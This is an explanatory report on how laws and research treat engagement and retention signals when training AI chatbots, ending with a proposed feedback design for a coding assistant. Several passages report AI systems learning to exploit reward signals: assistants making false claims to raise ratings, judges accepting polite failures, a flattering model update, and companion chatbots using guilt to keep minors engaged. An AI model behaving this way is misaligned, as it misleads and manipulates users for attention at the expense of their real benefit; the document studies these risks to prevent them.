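An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". A company that trained its chatbot to get more replies would have struggled to defend itself under this clause. The legislature removed it before passing the bill, so the final law allows a company to train for longer conversations as long as it also sends the reminders.

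New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Neither requirement limits what a company may use as a reward in training.

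Washington's House Bill 2225, as introduced in January 2026, required operators to take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from using "manipulative engagement techniques" that prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Its examples included prompting a child to come back for companionship and simulating loneliness or guilt when a child tries to leave. A rule like this applies to the chatbot's behavior, whatever caused it, so a company could still train on retention if it filtered out the listed techniques. However, the training would keep pushing the model towards those techniques or towards substitutes that the list doesn't mention.

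China's proposals go further into development. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and offer emotional interaction. The draft barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing people's social contact or inducing dependence. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and barred companion services from obstructing users who wanted to leave.

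Of these measures, the Chinese draft most plausibly covers the use of retention as a training reward. If a provider rewarded an AI companion for every return visit, a regulator could argue that dependence was a design goal. The provider could answer that its goal was a useful service and that it used return visits only to measure usefulness. OpenAI publicly gives the same reason for tracking return visits.

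The draft also required separate consent before a provider could train on users' interaction data, which could include records of when people stop replying, depending on how regulators define the term. But a company could still reward retention in training, using data from the people who agreed. The final rules may differ from the draft.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can investigate what companies reward even without a law on the subject. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, generate responses, and test for harm to children and teenagers before and after release. The Commission issued the orders under a power to study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law, so they do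 not forbid anything.

The Commission also enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which could give the companies' promises legal force. If a company publicly said that it did not optimize for non-beneficial time on its site, but its training records showed that it did, the Commission could treat the statement as deceptive. Deception would be harder to prove against a company that had promised nothing or had openly said engagement was its goal. The Commission would then have to show that the practice was unfair, which generally means proving substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh.

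## How can these signals be used without rewarding mere attention or trust?

A company can tie users' behaviour to a signal with a clearer meaning, wait for the outcome, ask users directly, or keep behaviour out of the training reward and use it for something else. Each method leaves gaps, so a careful company would combine several.

### Anchoring behaviour to one clear signal

Most behaviour is ambiguous, but a few actions have an obvious meaning. Twitter, for example, let people press "See less often" on a notification that recommended a tweet. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used this rare signal, which they call an anchor, to work out what more common signals mean.

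"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" represents whether a user values a notification as a hidden variable *V*, which is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The goal is to estimate *P*(*V* = 1 | everything the user did). The paper assumes that nobody presses "See less often" on a notification they value, so *P*(*V* = 1 | "See less often" pressed) = 0.

The method needs three further assumptions. The chance of pressing the button must depend on whether the user values the notification, whatever else the user did. Pressing it must not lead to any other recorded behaviour. And a press must mean the same thing whether or not the user had read the tweet.

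In an invented example of this estimate, Twitter sends 100,000 notifications chosen by its algorithm, and users click on 10,000 of them. The analyst assumes that users value half of the 100,000. Twitter also sends some notifications at random, which the analyst assumes nobody values, and users click on 7.5% of those. At that rate, users would click on about 3,750 of the 50,000 unvalued notifications that the algorithm chose. The other 6,250 clicks would be on notifications that users value, so a clicked notification has about a 62.5% chance of being valued.

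The method then uses the anchor to interpret what people do after clicking. If users press "See less often" on 150 of the notifications they clicked, that is 4% of the 3,750 they didn't value. If users reply to 1,000 tweets and press the button on 4 of them, the same 4% rate implies that they didn't value about 100 of those tweets. A tweet that gets a reply therefore has a 90% chance of being valued.

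Milli and colleagues fitted a fuller version of this model to three days of Twitter's data. The last column shows their results without the link between reading a tweet and pressing the button.

| What the user did | Estimated chance of value | Estimate without that link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification inside the app | 65.2% | 31.6% |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 68.5% | 44.2% |
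| Watched a video | 77.2% | 25.4% |
| Followed a link | 83.6% | 32.0% |
| Replied | 93.2% | 57.0% |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 94.8% | 24.5% |

People often have to read a tweet before they can reject it, so they press the button more often after a click. Suppose users in the example press it 1,000 times in all, or on 2% of the unvalued notifications. An analyst who applied that rate to the 150 presses on clicked notifications would conclude that 7,500 of the 10,000 clicks were on unvalued notifications, and would take clicking as a sign of dislike.

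The evidence that the model measures value is limited. Milli and colleagues checked that its estimates were plausible, for instance that a reply counts for more than a click, but did not compare the estimates with what users said they valued. They also acknowledge that an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them for reasons other than value, which would distort the comparison with random notifications. If Twitter used the estimates as a reward, it might promote tweets that provoke angry replies, because the model gives any reply a high score.

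For an AI assistant, the anchor could be a user's stated reason for leaving. "I gave up" is a good candidate, because it comes last and few people would say it after getting what they needed. "I got what I needed" is riskier, because it is stronger evidence from someone who has run the code than from someone who has just read an answer about unfamiliar law. That breaks the assumption that the anchor always means the same thing. An estimate anchored only on "I gave up" would still count it as a success when someone left happy with a wrong answer.

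### Waiting for the outcome

A company can avoid some of these errors by learning from what happens after the session. *Learning through Discernment* tested how much the source of feedback matters by retraining small language models every night on the attempts a judge accepted. It covers 127 training runs, the longest lasting a simulated year.

In a shopping task, the simulated customers knew whether the purchase was right. When the judge used the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the judge was another small model that read the customers' reactions, three of five runs collapsed after the first night. In each of those three, the judge had accepted one to three failures as successes because the customers were polite. When the assistant bought nothing for one customer, the customer replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so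 much for trying to help me!"

A later version of the judge first decided whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result and ignored it if it wasn't. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%. Four of five runs scored 53–60 after two weeks, close to the 63 achieved with true outcomes. But clear verdicts were rare, so those runs had about two examples a day to learn from instead of 20. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, and *Learning through Discernment* does not establish why.

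Reading reactions more accurately didn't help in a customer-service task where customers asked for changes to bookings or orders but couldn't see the database that recorded them. Customers sincerely thanked the assistant for work it hadn't done, and 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. Training on customers' reactions lowered the larger model's success rate from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, so the reactions explain only part of the fall. The difference between the two methods was clearest on airline bookings, where the model's final success rate was 35% with true outcomes and 2% with customers' reactions.

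*Learning through Discernment* concludes that a system should trust a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. Its evidence comes from simulated users and very small models, and in the shopping task those models mostly learned to complete a purchase. The rule seems sound for larger models too, because people can't report failures they don't know about.

When real outcomes take too long to arrive, a company can simulate them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this for a shopping assistant in *RLHS*. A simulated customer talks to the assistant, decides whether to buy, and rates the assistant only after learning whether the product meets their requirement. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, which the assistant can influence with false claims. Those claims can't change the simulated outcome, provided the simulator doesn't rely on them.

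The researchers then tested two versions of an assistant with 200 people. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. Buying nothing scored 0.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
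|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (wanting to return the product) | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have found the two versions about equally good. But a missing product feature is easy to simulate and recognize, unlike the consequences of career advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture outcomes that develop over many steps.

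Delayed ratings from real users avoid that problem, though they are harder to collect. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built a browser extension that asks users for a rating after a conversation and again when a related email arrives. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 of their 182 conversations a second time, on average 44 hours later. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned it was no longer in force.

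With eight people and five kinds of rating, the fall in trust (*p* = 0.045) could be due to chance. The extension matches emails to conversations by the words they share, so it can miss outcomes or prompt the user about the wrong one.

A delayed survey can also reveal benefits that retention misses. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which a single chatbot session reduced distress seven days later, compared with only answering questionnaires. A reward for return visits would give that session no credit if the person never needed another one.

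### Tracking the mouse and eyes

Tracking mouse and eye movements can help predict which response a person prefers. Chang and colleagues recorded both about ten times a second, using ordinary webcams for the eye tracking, while 59 paid workers asked chatbots 1,336 sets of questions. In 695 comparisons between two responses, a model that used only the text predicted the worker's preference 55% of the time, and one that used the movements did so 64% of the time. Without the eye data, accuracy was still 63%, so a company could get most of the gain without a camera.

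Eight small language models were trained using the predictions, and another AI model scored their responses from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.12 points with the text-only predictions and 0.35 with mouse data. Adding eye-tracking data to the mouse data cut the gain to 0.19, perhaps because webcam tracking is noisy.

Participants tended to spend more time on responses they liked, so a reward based on these movements could favour text that is slow to read. That didn't happen in this single round of training, where responses became about 11% shorter with mouse data. A more serious problem is that Chang and colleagues chose topics that people had heard of but didn't know well, so most participants could not have noticed a subtle mistake. The model may therefore have become better at predicting which response they would trust.

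Collecting these signals can also invade users' privacy. Chang and colleagues warn that their work might encourage companies to track people's mouse or even eye movements without consent. The extension built by Gebreegziabher and colleagues is a better precedent for handling sensitive data. It stores the browsing history on the user's computer and asks permission to share only the part between a conversation and its follow-up.

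### Asking people, and waiting longer for the answer

A company can avoid much of this guesswork by asking a random sample of users a short question. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects experience with such questions from a workshop that included staff from seven large platforms. A random sample is more representative than voluntary ratings, where a few heavy users can supply most of the answers. The results can still be biased if some people are less willing to reply than others.

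Survey wording matters a great deal. Participants said that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding". Some platforms ask about the last session at the start of the next one. This would be a bad way to study abandonment, because people who never come back don't see the question.

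Companies also train models to predict how people they didn't ask would answer. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. A reward based on such a model would mostly reflect the model's errors and assumptions.

The workshop also discussed quality scores, which rate an item separately from how much people engage with it. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5%, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month they were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

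Cunningham and colleagues note that companies typically run the experiments that decide a launch for one or two weeks. A test that short would probably have rejected YouTube's change. Both cases come from quotations and leaked documents and concern feeds, so they don't show how long a test of an assistant would need to run. The outcome measured was later use rather than benefit to users, but the cases show that a company can lose users by chasing engagement.

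Measuring benefit directly takes large samples. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. Narrower questions, such as whether people had received unwanted messages, are easier to answer.

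### Taking the product away

Researchers can find out what would have happened without a product by taking it away from a random group of users. Surveys of current users don't show this. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for productivity.

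Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and among those who answered a survey two weeks later the difference was 0.16. Retention data would not have shown this effect. People in that group also met more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead of asking AI. The researchers found no significant difference in time spent working, emotional state or general well-being.

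Everyone in the study had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study, much like METR's second trial with developers, left out the people who would have lost the most by giving it up. Participants also knew which group they were in, and the same working hours may have produced less work.

Withholding one feature is easier, because a company can release it to a random subset of users. It should then compare everyone who has access, including those who never use the feature, with everyone who doesn't, because comparing users with non-users would bring back selection bias. If access saves people an average of three minutes a week and half of them use the feature, it saves its users an average of six minutes a week, provided that access does nothing for the rest.

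*Directional AI Advice* (2026) compares patients with and without access to a health chatbot. Those with access were less satisfied overall and less inclined to follow medical advice. The chatbot may have misled them or given them good reasons to question their doctors, and the paper does not assess whether they were better off on balance. Withholding a product can show what effects it has, but someone still has to decide which of those effects are good.

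### Finding failures and stopping releases

A company can use people's behaviour to choose which conversations to review, without using it as a reward. A wrong guess then wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time but doesn't affect the model's training.

Complaints alone would miss most failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an AI model to examine 100,000 conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. It found failures in 63% of them, and 79% of those failures were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The most common type was "the walkaway", in which the conversation ends unresolved without the user saying anything went wrong. When newer models answered 2,000 of the same opening messages, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most failures were still invisible.

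These labels are too uncertain to train on. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), which uses the same categories, calls the walkaway the hardest to identify, because the only evidence is a missing signal. Two AI models agreed on 94% of the failure labels, but both worked from the same summaries, and nobody asked the users. Even the human judges in Hicke and Tomlinson's study often disagreed about whether a task was complete.

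A company can also choose the best version by other measures, such as tests of accuracy, then block its release if cancellations or complaints have risen. Retention isn't part of the score, so there is less pressure towards flattery than if it were. Meta kept its reply predictions out of the main reward for its character chatbots, which limits the pressure in a similar way.

A rule that rejects any release that lowers use would have blocked YouTube's change after three weeks, and it would block an assistant that solved problems in fewer visits. It would have let through the flattering GPT-4o update, which reportedly brought people back more often, so an unexplained rise in use should prompt a review too. The company also has to limit how many measures it checks, because with 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless release will set off at least one alarm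 64% of the time.

### A design for one assistant

Suppose a company sells a writing and coding assistant by monthly subscription, and people have 500,000 sessions with it each week. It could adopt these rules:

| Event | Permitted use | Forbidden use |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored suggestion that stayed on screen long enough to read | Train the filter that decides when to show suggestions | Label the suggested text as bad |
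| Ended session | Choose sessions for review or for an exit question | Label the last answer as good or bad |
| Cancellation | Ask for a reason, and pause a release if cancellations rise | Penalize the responses that came before it, or train the assistant to talk people out of leaving |

The filter still shows a random 2% of the suggestions it would normally hide, to collect data for retraining. The text is judged by how much of it people keep.

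After a random 1% of sessions, the assistant asks why the person is leaving and offers four answers: "I got what I needed", "I gave up", "I'll come back to this" and "I can't tell yet". If a fifth of people reply, the company gets 1,000 answers a week. Two days later, the company asks those who agreed to a follow-up whether the result was right and how they checked it. Only results that people could check, such as code they had run, may enter the training data.

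The answers can understate how many people give up. If 15% of people give up but they reply half as often as everyone else, only about 8% of the answers will be "I gave up". The company can still compare two versions if this difference in reply rates is the same for both. With traffic split equally, it would need a little over two weeks to detect a drop from 15% to 11%, and more than nine weeks to detect a drop to 13%.

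People who cancel see one optional question about why. Cancellations happen too rarely and too late to help judge a particular response, but the company can investigate reasons that come up repeatedly. It also withholds each major new feature from a random 5% of users for six months, long enough to see effects that a two-week test would miss. Some mistakes won't become apparent within two days, or ever, so experts check a random sample of legal, medical and financial answers.

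Before each test, the company writes down what would count as harm, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends for long-term studies. Suppose a new version shortens sessions and reduces return visits by 2%, but the share of "I gave up" responses falls from 15% to 11% and the follow-up results are no worse. The company releases it. If another version increases return visits by 3% and more people say they got what they needed, but the share who report two days later that the result was wrong rises from 6% to 9%, the company holds it back.
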